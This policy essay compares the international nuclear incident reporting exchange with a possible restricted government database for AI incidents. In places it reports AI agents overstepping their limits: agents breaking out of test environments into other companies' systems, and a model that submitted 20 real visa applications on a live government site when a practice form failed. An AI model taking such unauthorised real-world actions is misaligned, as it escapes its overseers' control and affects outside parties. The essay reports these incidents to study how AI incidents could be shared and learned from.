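# Differences between nuclear operating experience sharing and a restricted international AI incident database

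## The two systems and how to compare them

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) is a restricted exchange in which governments send one another reports on safety-related events at nuclear power plants. The public cannot read these reports. "Operating experience" is the industry's term for what people learn from events, faults and near misses while a plant is in use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the exchange jointly with the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a branch of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The exchange began in 1980 and had 37 participating countries in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. Bilic Zabric and Zahradka's *International Reporting System for Operating Experience*, on a page last updated in 2012, put the number at 33.

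AI has no equivalent of the system through which states share reports of reactor events, and incidents in 2026 made this gap easier to see. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) breaking out of test environments and into other companies' systems. The public learned of these incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the affected companies and government evaluators. Whether states could share reports of AI incidents in the same way depends on what made the nuclear exchange workable, and on how many of those conditions can be reproduced or replaced for AI.

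### What a nuclear event report is

An event report is a technical account of something that went wrong at a plant, or nearly did, for people who run or oversee other plants. A relief valve that fails to open during a routine test belongs in the exchange even if the fault injures nobody and releases no radiation. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System* lists the loss of a relief valve's function during tests among its examples, and it also covers events without significant consequences that come close to being near misses.

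*The Role of the UK National Coordinators for International Operating Experience Report* (2021), guidance from the UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, contains a template showing what analysis an event report requires. The report begins with a short abstract and a narrative. A safety assessment then covers what the event did, what it could have done, which protective barriers failed and which one stopped it. The next section gives the direct and root causes. For the imagined valve, the direct cause might be corrosion and the root cause a maintenance schedule that left too long between inspections. Lessons follow from the causes, and corrective actions from the lessons. A sheet of standard codes identifies the failed system, the failed component and the type of cause.

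An event's severity is a poor guide to the value of reporting it. The British nuclear regulator advises its staff that the best reason to share an event is that it taught somebody something new. Recipients want to know whether the same thing could happen in their own countries. Officials from 23 countries met near Paris in autumn 2025 to review recent events, partly to decide whether they needed to follow up on that question, according to the NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems*.

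The government of each participating country designates authorised users, and the intended readers include regulators, power companies, reactor manufacturers and research institutes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reminds British users that the databases' terms forbid them from sharing the contents with anyone outside this group. The secrecy covers individual reports more than the lessons in them, because overviews of the lessons are published. PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system* summarises one for 2015 to 2017.

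This is very different from what people usually mean by "an IAEA for AI". Most readers know the agency for its inspectors, who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and AI proposals tend to draw on that role. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a catalogue of seven institutional models for governing AI internationally, in which the IAEA recurs as an example of a body that enforces standards or restrictions. The IRS has no enforcement role, and its participants report their own mishaps to one another. A government that would never admit foreign inspectors to its AI laboratories might still agree to share such reports, so the familiar objections to an AI inspectorate do not automatically apply.

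### The AI counterpart

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts in a way that could have caused it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a United States government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government.

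An AI version of the IRS would be a database in which governments filed reports on events like this one and read each other's. Only users authorised by those governments would have access. An entry on the visa applications might include the model's permissions, what it did with them, which safeguard should have stopped it and what Anthropic changed afterwards. The American authorities would file the entry, and their counterparts in Japan or France could then ask whether agents being tested in their own countries had the same route to the open internet.

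Such an exchange needs both incident reporting and information sharing, which are easy to confuse. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the American standards institute, distinguishes the two. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated public authority. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Despite the word "reporting" in its name, the IRS is mostly for information sharing, but it would have little to share if plant operators did not first report to their own regulators.

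No restricted AI incident database shared between governments is in operation. The nearest thing is a voluntary pilot that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed in October 2026, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026). EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) noted that the proposal had no timetable.

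Domestic incident reporting is weak too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The authors warn against treating their sample as a ranking, and an assessment based on public documents could miss arrangements that governments have not disclosed. Still, a country must collect incident reports before it can share them internationally. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

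Companies have moved faster among themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details on how they use the agreement. A newer proposal from the Linux Foundation, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers", according to CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*. Both channels are restricted, but neither is an exchange between states.

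The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* gives governments a basis for a common reporting form. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. These would help officials compare reports, but the framework neither requires anyone to write reports nor creates a shared database for them.

### The public databases

Two well-known collections of AI incidents already exist, and both are open to everyone. The older is the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Sean McGregor, recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that he started work on it in late 2018 with aviation and nuclear power in mind. By September 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1697. Recent entries included an AI note-taking tool that put a false claim of illegal drug use into an Australian patient's medical record, and police officers who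 used licence-plate readers to follow their partners.

Most of this material comes from the press. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that, because no one is legally required to report incidents, the database relies on those notorious enough to reach the popular or research press. It therefore advises users to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents" only. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that four named individuals had submitted half of the incidents, and that American and European newspapers were the top sources.

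The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, formerly the AI Incidents Monitor, automates work that the older database does largely by hand. It draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and everything else. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The broad sense of "AI incident" covers both. The OECD accepts that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents and hazards, and plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions.

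News coverage records visible harm reasonably well but is much weaker on causes. A reporter can establish that the note-taking tool invented a drug habit, but not which change to the product made that more likely, or how many similar errors doctors caught before they reached a patient's file. Coverage also depends on what interests editors. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how attention shifts between themes such as deepfakes, child safety and privacy. A rising count may mean more incidents or just more articles. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, judges both collections better suited to public accountability than to government use, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that data on non-public incidents may be crucial for estimating risk.

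McGregor hoped that companies and governments would contribute that private material, but he concedes that after eight years this has not happened as he wished. He explains that a careful written account of how a product hurt someone would help a plaintiff's lawyer, so the companies that understand a failure best have the strongest reason not to write it down. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo that proposes a confidential American system, similarly concludes that without legal guarantees of confidentiality, databases mostly store what the media have already covered.

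This is the best argument for a restricted database, but limiting who may read a shared report does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. An AI exchange might therefore need protection from lawsuits as well as confidentiality between governments.

### Three questions for each difference

Nobody needs persuading that a chatbot is unlike a reactor. A list of differences, however long, does not show that an exchange would fail, because many of them may have nothing to do with why the nuclear one works. A fairer test takes each feature of the nuclear exchange and asks three things about it:

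1. What job did the feature do?
2. Does AI lack it?
3. Could something else do the same job?

A difference counts against the comparison only if the job is needed and no substitute exists.

The most obvious difference is that reactors are physical, while a model is a very large file of numbers. Engineers can remove a failed reactor part, find the crack and tell other plants where to look. A model has no part they can examine this way. But much of what nuclear operators learn has little to do with parts. The overview for 2015 to 2017 grouped its lessons into equipment issues, human performance, and management and oversight. The IAEA analysed the 65 reports that countries filed in 2024 and again found a need to learn about human performance and leadership as well as equipment (*Nuclear Safety Review 2025*, 2025).

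The lesson from the visa applications also doesn't depend on hardware. An agent that cannot reach the practice page may find the real one, and any laboratory can check its own tests for that. The physical difference therefore matters only if it changes what people can learn from a report, which it might. If Anthropic could not explain why its model looked for the live site, or if the next model behaved differently for reasons nobody understood, other laboratories would learn little beyond what had happened. The difficulty would then be in explaining the behaviour and in how long the explanation stays true, and evidence can settle both.

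The third question needs a strict standard, because a substitute can be proposed for almost anything. An arrangement that already works in another industry deserves more weight than one that exists only in a proposal. For example, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, warns that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting. It points to European aviation law, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of those who report. This is a serious candidate, but it is less certain to suit AI, because with only a handful of companies at the frontier, an anonymous report may still be easy to trace.

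Six features of the nuclear exchange look important enough to test.

| Feature | Its job in the nuclear exchange | What to ask about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed operators | Somebody who knows the facts has a duty to report them | Who has that duty when a developer, a business customer and a user all played a part? |
| A regulator at each end | One public body checks and sends the report, and another gets it to the people who can act on it | Which office would do this, and with what powers? |
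| Shared designs | Readers can tell whether their own plant has the same weakness | Do different companies' models fail in the same ways? |
| Physical failures | Engineers can find a cause and say what to inspect | Can a developer explain the behaviour well enough for others to test for it? |
| A fixed location | Each event falls to one country | Should the report come from the developer's home state or from the state where the harm occurred? |
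| Tolerable secrecy | Useful detail reaches those who need it, and a leak would do limited damage | Would the same detail help an attacker or a rival? |

Some of the six features depend on others. A regulator can pass on only what an operator tells it, and in Britain the licensed operators have written most of the reports themselves. A fixed location determines which regulator is responsible. When designs are shared, readers already know the machine, so a report can be short and reveal less. A substitute for one feature may therefore look adequate but fail because it relies on another feature that AI also lacks.

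## The rules of the nuclear exchange: licensed operators and a regulator at each end

The founding rules of the IRS are short. Countries began trying out the exchange after the Three Mile Island accident exposed how poorly they shared experience. The OECD's governing Council later formalized it, recommending that member countries require their "competent authorities" to exchange information on safety-related incidents. The Council did not ask countries to create such authorities or to license plant operators, presumably because countries with reactors already did both.

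An AI exchange could not assume a licensed operator and a regulator at each end, as the nuclear exchange does, because in many countries nobody could say which office was the competent authority for an AI incident or which company had to answer to it.

### What a report contains

Under the OECD's rules, a detailed report has twelve fields. The first ones identify the plant's name, unit number and licensee (the organisation with the state's permission to run the plant), the date, the reactor's type and manufacturer, and its authorised electrical output. The next ones cover the systems or components affected, the condition of the plant beforehand, how staff detected the incident, and any radiation exposure or release. The last four cover the description, causes, lessons and actions, as the British template does. The OECD also wanted material specifications and design descriptions where they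 would help a reader follow the event.

Unlike European aviation reports, the nuclear form keeps the names, so an engineer abroad can see the reactor type and maker and tell at once whether to read on.

Eight criteria determine which incidents belong in the exchange. The right-hand column below lists preconditions that the OECD does not state but that its wording depends on.

| Criterion | Example | What has to exist beforehand |
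|---|---|---|
| Significant release of, or exposure to, radioactive material | A worker receives a dose above the authorised limit | A limit that somebody has set |
| Significant degradation of safety-related systems | The emergency generators fail | Agreement on which systems matter for safety |
| Significant deficiencies in design, construction, operation or safety evaluation | Staff discover a major condition that nobody had analysed | A safety analysis on file |
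| Significant generic problems | An incident has implications for similar facilities | Similar facilities |
| Significant consequential actions | The safety authority changes a licence or a design after an incident | An authority with the power to do so |
| Potential safety significance | A near miss has no significant consequences | People who can judge how close it came |
| Unusual external events | An earthquake exceeds the one the plant can safely shut down in | A design standard for earthquakes |
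| Significant public interest | Only incidents with direct relevance to plant safety count | A way to tell safety relevance from publicity |

All three examples under the radiation criterion refer to "authorised limits", which are written in advance and set how much radiation the plant may release and how large a dose a worker may receive. The criterion on unanalysed conditions is similar because staff can recognise a surprise only if they have a record of what they expected. For the AI agent that submitted real visa applications, the equivalent would be a statement, written before the test, of which websites the agent was allowed to reach. AI reporting thresholds will have to either include such a baseline or be written so that they don't need one.

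The OECD also expected countries to report quickly. A country was to send either a short report within one month of the incident or its discovery, or a detailed report, normally within three months. If it sent a short report, it had to send a detailed one later. The secretariat had three working days to forward each report to the other participants.

That timetable was relaxed during the 1980s because users wanted better analysis, according to a short history of the exchange in the IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* (2018), a safety guide that does not cover security events. Nuclear regulators could prefer a good explanation to a quick one because a reactor runs for decades and the same valve will still be in use next year. An AI developer may have replaced its model before a three-month report reaches anyone.

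The current rulebook is the IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2022), which replaced a 2010 edition and has a companion volume on coding events. By then the exchange already differed from the OECD's text. The IAEA had opened it in 1983 to all its member states with nuclear power programmes, so the list of participants now includes China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia as well as the United States. The exchange now uses English, where participants could once choose English or French. The short report, once the normal way to meet the one-month deadline, is now optional and meant for time-sensitive information, according to NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020).

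The OECD wanted countries to report any incident that met the criteria. The biggest change is that a country now files a report when its national coordinator, the person it appoints to run its side of the exchange, thinks the event is of international interest. The IAEA notes that even in the early years, coordinators chose what to report mainly by their own judgement, with a minimum of one report per reactor unit per year.

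### One report from plant to plant

Suppose the corroded relief valve from the earlier example fails its test and a technician logs the fault. The IAEA recommends that everyone on site, including contractors, be able to report faults, anonymously if they wish, and that managers tell them the outcome. A team with technical and human-factors expertise then screens the entry for what the fault caused and what it could have caused, which determines how much effort goes into the investigation. A fault with major lessons calls for a formal root cause analysis, while for a lesser one the plant only needs to find and correct the apparent cause.

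Investigators also ask whether other valves have corroded, which the IAEA calls the "extent of condition", and whether the overlong maintenance interval that caused the corrosion applies to other equipment, the "extent of cause". Managers then approve corrective actions, assign responsibility for them and track them to completion. Later they check whether the actions worked.

The licensee reports to its national regulator, first in a quick, brief report and then in full. The regulator's staff screen the event again, checking that the report is accurate and complete, confirming how serious the fault was, and asking for more information if needed. They may also investigate it themselves or require further repairs. The national coordinator then decides whether other countries could learn from the valve fault. If so, the coordinator codes the report and submits it.

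A small secretariat sits at the centre of the exchange. The NEA handled incoming reports until 1995, when the IAEA took over processing and quality checks. Finished reports go onto a website, and registered users receive an email. Under the OECD's rules, the secretariat could also approach a country about an incident it had heard of elsewhere that seemed to meet the criteria. Any participant could ask for more detail through the secretariat, and the answer went to all participants. The secretariat had only these mild forms of pressure.

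In each receiving country, the coordinator decides who gets the report. Germany gives this job to GRS, a technical support organisation. GRS also checks whether the lessons apply to German plants and drafts recommendations where they do, as its head of plant engineering explained in the IAEA's *Now Available*. Coordinators also meet in person, and at their 2025 meeting they heard more than 20 presentations on recent events, according to the NEA.

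The report finally reaches another licensee, whose staff screen it again. They check whether they have similar equipment, whether the same event could happen at their plant, and whether their managers plan maintenance in the same way. The IAEA warns them against dismissing a foreign event solely because their plant has a different design. If they decide that a significant event does not apply to them, they should write down why. Their own regulator can inspect whether they used the report properly.

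Very little of this work is international. The shared database carries explanations of faults from one national system to staff in others whose job is to act on them. A group of governments could build a similar database for AI in a few months, but without such national systems it would contain only what companies chose to report, and only people who happened to look would see it.

The IAEA also runs similar exchanges for installations that differ from one another much more than power reactors do. One, set up in 1997 for research reactors, now has more than fifty participating states. Another, for nuclear fuel facilities such as uranium mills and reprocessing plants, has about thirty members. This level of membership suggests that an exchange does not need near-identical machines, though it does not show how much anyone learned. All these exchanges still have a national coordinator, and an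 identifiable operator behind each report.

### Who may read the reports

The intended readers of the IRS include power companies and manufacturers as well as governments. The OECD made this possible with two classes of secrecy. Reports were normally "Restricted", which let the receiving authority decide how widely to circulate them within its country, provided they were used for "official purposes". A reporting country could instead ask for "Confidential" treatment. Then only the organisations and people on a named list received the report, and none of them could pass it on without the reporting country's permission.

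Access widened in 2006, when the IAEA moved the database to the web and plant operators could reach it easily for the first time. Users get passwords on a need-to-know basis. The NEA and IAEA say that keeping the public out encourages people in the industry to disclose details of incidents and what plants did about them. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence of what countries would have withheld from an open system.

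The events are often public anyway. American plants' reports to their regulator, the NRC, are searchable online back to January 1980, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' citizen guide, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2*. The NRC also posts event notices, though its *Event Notification Report for May 28, 2026* (2026) lists none for the period it covers. National authorities file notices on a public site hosted by the IAEA (2026) and co-sponsored by the NEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators. A restricted exchange can therefore exist alongside a public record. This matters for AI because a common fear about a closed database is that it would hide incidents from the public.

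The OECD also let countries without reactors join as observers and receive the reports, provided they agreed to start reporting if they ever acquired a reactor. Most states that might join an AI exchange have no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). Observer status would suit these states less well than it suits countries without reactors, which have no reactor events to report. A state without a frontier developer may still have many AI incidents involving foreign models, in its hospitals and ministries, so it would need to be a full participant from the start.

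### What a licence adds

No rule of the exchange can force a country to report. The OECD classes its Recommendations as political commitments without legal force, and participation in the IRS is voluntary. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, however, is a binding treaty, in force since 1996 and with 96 parties at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA. Article 19 obliges each state to take appropriate steps to ensure that licence holders report significant incidents to the regulator in good time, and that the country uses existing channels to share important experience with others. The duty to share abroad is looser than the duty to report at home, since each state judges which experience is "important".

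National licensing compels operators to report. In practice, a licence gives the regulator several kinds of power over a particular organisation at a particular site.

A nuclear regulator can demand information from operators. The IAEA lists twelve kinds of event that regulators should, at a minimum, require plants to report. They include any shutdown required by the plant's operating limits, a single cause that badly weakens a safety system, and a condition that the safety analysis did not cover. American rules call for immediate notice of some events and a written report within 60 days, according to a draft of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reporting guidelines.

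Many of the reporting triggers are specific events, which leaves little room for argument. UCS describes a plant where the main feedwater pumps tripped and a backup system started automatically. All the safety equipment worked as designed, but the automatic start was itself reportable, so the plant had to notify the regulator without first deciding whether the event was harmful or embarrassing.

The regulator can also check the reports it receives. NRC inspectors verify that licensees' written reports are accurate and complete, judge whether the corrective actions are appropriate, consider whether the event warrants a special inspection, and look for missing reports. They have the right to read a company's logs on site, so a company that submits a misleading event report has to expect that inspectors may compare it with those logs.

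If the proposed repair is too weak, the regulator can order a better one. The IAEA advises regulators to require extra corrective actions when they are needed for safety and then to monitor the work. A plant's operating limits can already oblige it to shut down, and an authority that grants permission to operate can suspend or withdraw it. Closure is rare, but the threat gives a manager reason to report the valve, because hiding it to avoid some paperwork and a repair could put the licence at risk.

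Such power could easily make staff hide their mistakes, so the IAEA asks managers to foster a "just culture". Workers do not face punishment for acts in keeping with their training and experience, though gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. Investigations should establish facts without assigning blame or liability. This approach protects workers from their employers better than it protects employers in court, so it would not remove AI companies' fear of lawsuits.

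The licence requires someone who knows what happened to tell a public body that can check the account. That requirement is essential, but the licence itself may be replaceable. A legislature could separately impose a duty to report, with penalties for silence, and give a regulator the right to inspect records and the authority to order changes or suspend a model's use. A law with only the reporting duty would be a much weaker substitute, because the regulator would have no way of knowing about unreported incidents.

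### How many reports, and how well they work

The exchange is small. Countries submitted 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, or 82 a year. The IAEA counted 442 operating reactors in 2020, according to Energy Central's *IAEA*, a trade-site summary of the agency's data. Taking that as the size of the fleet, the calculation is simple:

82 reports ÷ 442 reactors ≈ 0.19 reports per reactor per year

The average reactor therefore produces one report every five or six years. The original minimum of one report per reactor per year would mean more than 440 reports a year from a fleet of this size. According to the NEA and IAEA, annual reports peaked at 231 in 1985, fell to a low of 63 in 2002 and stood at 77 in 2018. The figure for 2024 was 65.

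The small number of reports is partly deliberate. A coordinator who forwards only events with lessons for other countries will forward few, and the demand for fuller analysis made each report more work to write. NEA and IAEA caution that the number of reports is not a measure of how safe plants are. A small collection can also be enough to learn from. Vital and colleagues (2020), studying reactors of the type that Brazil operates, had 293 IRS events from a single decade, far more than a small national fleet would produce alone.

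But selection cannot explain everything. A voluntary system that relies on one official's judgement in each country will be uneven, and an outsider cannot tell whether a low number of reports reflects few events or neglected reporting. The NEA and IAEA appeal to national organisations to put enough resources into timely reporting.

Using the reports has proved harder than collecting them. Some plants still fail to do it after four decades of practice, even with a licensed operator and a regulator at each end of the exchange. Reviewers of the 2015 to 2017 reports found events that closely resembled ones from earlier years, and inferred that plants had not always carried out the earlier fixes effectively. An IAEA official said the agency's review missions had found insufficient use of operating experience to be a root cause of a number of significant events. Human performance was a factor in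 153 of the 246 reports, or 62%. Plants can't correct such problems by replacing parts. They have to retrain people and rewrite procedures, often in response to an event at a plant on another continent.

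## Engineering cases: when one failure teaches another operator

A report from one reactor can help another only if the two are alike in whatever caused the trouble and somebody acts on the report. Two cases help to separate these conditions. In the first, a warning did not pass between two American plants with reactors from the same maker. In the second, a minor mishap in Sweden led regulators in several countries to re-examine plants that differed from the Swedish one in many details.

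### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Water escaped and the pressure fell, but the level in the pressurizer rose. The operators thought the high level meant the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

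The gauge misled the operators because the leak was at the top. Water moved up towards the opening, and as the pressure dropped, steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed more water into the tank. The reactor therefore looked too full when it was running short of water. The leak caused no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

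On 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open in the second unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A control room light seemed to show that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the closing signal had been sent. The operators again relied on the pressurizer level and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Much of the core was uncovered, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

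Several people had seen the danger. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse event could well have uncovered the core if the reactor had been at full power. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis of the misleading gauge in April 1978, and the company took nine months to reply. Nobody passed these warnings on to the utilities that ran the reactors. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers.

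Even a clear warning from another plant might have been missed at Three Mile Island. The analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions for screening them. Their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

The lesson was easy to transfer. The two plants had the same maker and the same physics, engineers understood the cause, and the remedy was simply not to cut the emergency flow just because the pressurizer looked full. The lesson did not reach the other plant because nobody made sure that it did. An NEA committee had approved an international system for collecting operating experience in 1978, but the system was not yet running when the accident happened, according to the NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback*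 (2015).

An AI developer is in much the same position as Babcock & Wilcox was. A hospital that uses a model sees only its own failures, while the developer may hear of similar ones from hundreds of customers. These customers may all be running exactly the same model, which would give them more in common than any two power plants have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in such a model can spread to every application that depends on it.

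This kind of likeness is only a limited reason to build an international database. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can repair the model for every customer with one update, and no government has to circulate the repair. The developer cannot do this for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a warning to users would still be valuable. For the most part, though, a database would be worth building only if developers could learn from one another's incidents.

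### Barsebäck

On 28 July 1992 the Swedish power company Sydkraft was restarting the second reactor at its Barsebäck plant after the annual shutdown. A leaking pilot valve caused a safety valve to open, and the jet of steam tore about 200 kilograms of mineral wool insulation off nearby equipment. Roughly half of the insulation washed into the pool that supplies the emergency pumps and partly blocked two strainers, the screens that keep debris out of the pumps. About an hour later one pump showed signs of cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles that can stop a pump from delivering water. The operators cleared the strainers by flushing water backwards through them, according to the NRC's *Partial Plugging of Suppression Pool Strainers at a Foreign BWR* (1992).

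Barsebäck's safety analysis had assumed that nobody would need to flush the strainers in the first ten hours after a loss of cooling water. The event was mild because the reactor had barely started up and no pipe had broken. The Swedish regulator reasoned that operators would have too little time to flush the strainers after a large pipe break at full power, according to an event report reposted by Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy. The regulator kept the reactor and four others of similar design shut until their owners had dealt with the problem.

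The NRC sent its notice to every American reactor licensee nine weeks after the event. The agency had studied clogged strainers in the 1980s and decided that the risk did not justify modifying existing plants, but it now reopened the question. Its staff made rough calculations for every American boiling water reactor, the type used at Barsebäck, and found that after some large pipe breaks the emergency pumps could lose the inlet pressure they need. European regulators had begun new experiments on how steam jets shred insulation. When the NRC's staff compared the results with their own older tests, they concluded that the earlier work had underestimated the debris.

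In January 1994 officials and plant owners met in Stockholm to compare repairs. Some owners had replaced mineral wool insulation with fibreglass or reflective metal. Others had fitted gauges to detect a blockage, made it possible to flush the strainers or planned to enlarge them, in some cases from 5 square metres to more than 100. A month later, in *Debris Plugging of Emergency Core Cooling Suction Strainers* (1994), the NRC asked American operators of boiling water reactors to train their staff and prepare emergency measures within 90 days, and required each of them to answer in writing and under oath.

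The NRC called the problem "plant specific" because the plants did not all have the same insulation or strainers, but many of them shared a mistaken assumption. American guidance from 1974 let designers assume that debris would block half of a strainer's area, whatever insulation the plant used. European countries had followed this guidance, although European experiments later in that decade indicated that it was inadequate, according to *The CSNI/PWG-1 international task group on ECCS reliability*. Regulators and the industry had considered the matter settled until Barsebäck.

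In the mid-1990s they again settled the issue too early. Researchers later found that chemicals in the hot water could form deposits that clog a strainer further, and that debris small enough to pass through the strainer could block the fuel assemblies. Enlarging the strainers, as all Swedish plants did after 1992, had made the second problem worse. *Fibre Clogging in Nuclear Power Plants* (2020), from Sweden's radiation safety authority, SSM, lists more fibre passing through as a side effect. The NEA's *Updated Knowledge Base for Long Term Core Cooling Reliability* (2013) reports that some countries regarded the whole issue as closed while others were still working on it.

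An event report could have given other operators the first warning from Barsebäck, but learning the rest took two decades of calculations, workshops and experiments in purpose-built facilities. That work was worthwhile because the reactors were still running.

### What made the lessons portable, and whether AI has it

Both cases depended on people recognizing whether their own plant was similar to the one that had the problem. After the Swedish event, an American regulator could look up the strainers at each American plant and work out which plants were at risk. NRC staff got part of the design information from inspectors stationed at the sites. Applying the IRS criterion for generic problems also requires knowing which other facilities resemble the one that failed.

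Outsiders often lack this information about AI models, because developers rarely publish their training data and many keep the architecture secret. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models across three datasets, but could take architecture into account in only one, which covered openly available models. In another, they found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two. A regulator who learned of a dangerous fault in one would have had no obvious reason to check the other.

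Secrecy is a problem in the nuclear industry too. The NEA's experts on strainers complained that much of the data on debris reaching the fuel was proprietary. Nuclear regulators can work around this because they may inspect the plants they license. An AI regulator with similar access could compare confidential designs without publishing them, so this difference comes more from missing legal powers than from the technology.

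The physics that reactors share is harder to replace in an AI incident database. At a given pressure, water boils at the same temperature in Ohio and Pennsylvania, so an engineer who understood Davis-Besse could predict what would happen at Three Mile Island. No comparable theory lets a developer predict from a model's design that it will submit a real visa application when a practice page fails to load, so developers have to test the model to find out.

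One try tells them little, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and an agent may act differently each time. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs. A laboratory in another country that repeats the test ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing:

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

If a behaviour occurs in about 1% of runs, an operator would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A report that omits how often the failure occurred could therefore lead a reader to test for it only a few times and wrongly conclude that their own model is safe.

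Valves are unpredictable too, and the nine cases of valves sticking open at Babcock & Wilcox plants were a small share of all the times such valves operated. AI developers can copy the model that failed, put it back in the same situation and run it hundreds of times, an advantage that investigators of Three Mile Island didn't have.

Repeated runs also help identify causes. In the case of the visa applications, the agent may have misunderstood which site it was supposed to use, or it may have understood and gone ahead because its training rewarded finishing tasks. Anthropic could rerun the test with a clearer instruction, then with an explicit ban on live government sites, and see which change stopped the behaviour. If the clearer instruction were enough, other developers could check their own instructions the next day.

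Such experiments identify the circumstances that trigger a failure. They are much weaker at establishing what in the model or its training caused it, because many parts of the training may have contributed and repeating a full training run to test each one is expensive. Engineers could trace every step of the Barsebäck failure, from the steam jet to the impaired pump, whereas an AI investigator may be able to trace only the last few steps before a failure.

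But the nuclear standard of explanation is lower than Barsebäck suggests. Many IRS reports involve human performance, and an investigator can attribute an error to poor training or a confusing procedure without establishing the mental process behind it. Nuclear operators still find those reports useful. An AI exchange could accept a similar level of explanation, provided its reports separated what the developer had tested from what it only suspected.

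Whether others can copy a repair depends on where the developer makes it. A repair outside the model can be almost as specific as installing a larger strainer. For example, the developer can cut the test environment off from the internet, remove the agent's permission to submit forms, or require a person to approve each submission. Another company can make the same change without knowing anything about the developer's model.

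Repairs made inside a model are hard to transfer between developers. If one developer trains its model not to touch live sites, a competitor cannot install that training like a replacement part. It has to build its own version with its own data, then test whether it works. Later training adjusts the same parameters and can unintentionally weaken the correction, so the developer would have to repeat the test after every substantial update.

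Leading AI developers replace their models within months, but a failure can persist after the model in which it was found is replaced. In the data of Kim and colleagues, two Meta models released about two months apart in 2024 gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. The newer one added vision to the older text model, so this is an extreme case of inheritance. Successors that have less in common with their predecessors may well repeat fewer of the old mistakes, but a new version number is not evidence that they do. Rules about permissions and internet access last even longer because they do not belong to any one model.

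### Models from different developers fail alike

Different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes, so an AI exchange could offer more than advice about permissions. However, most of the research concerns wrong answers and faulty code rather than dangerous behaviour by agents.

Kim and colleagues drew two of their datasets from public leaderboards, which rank models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

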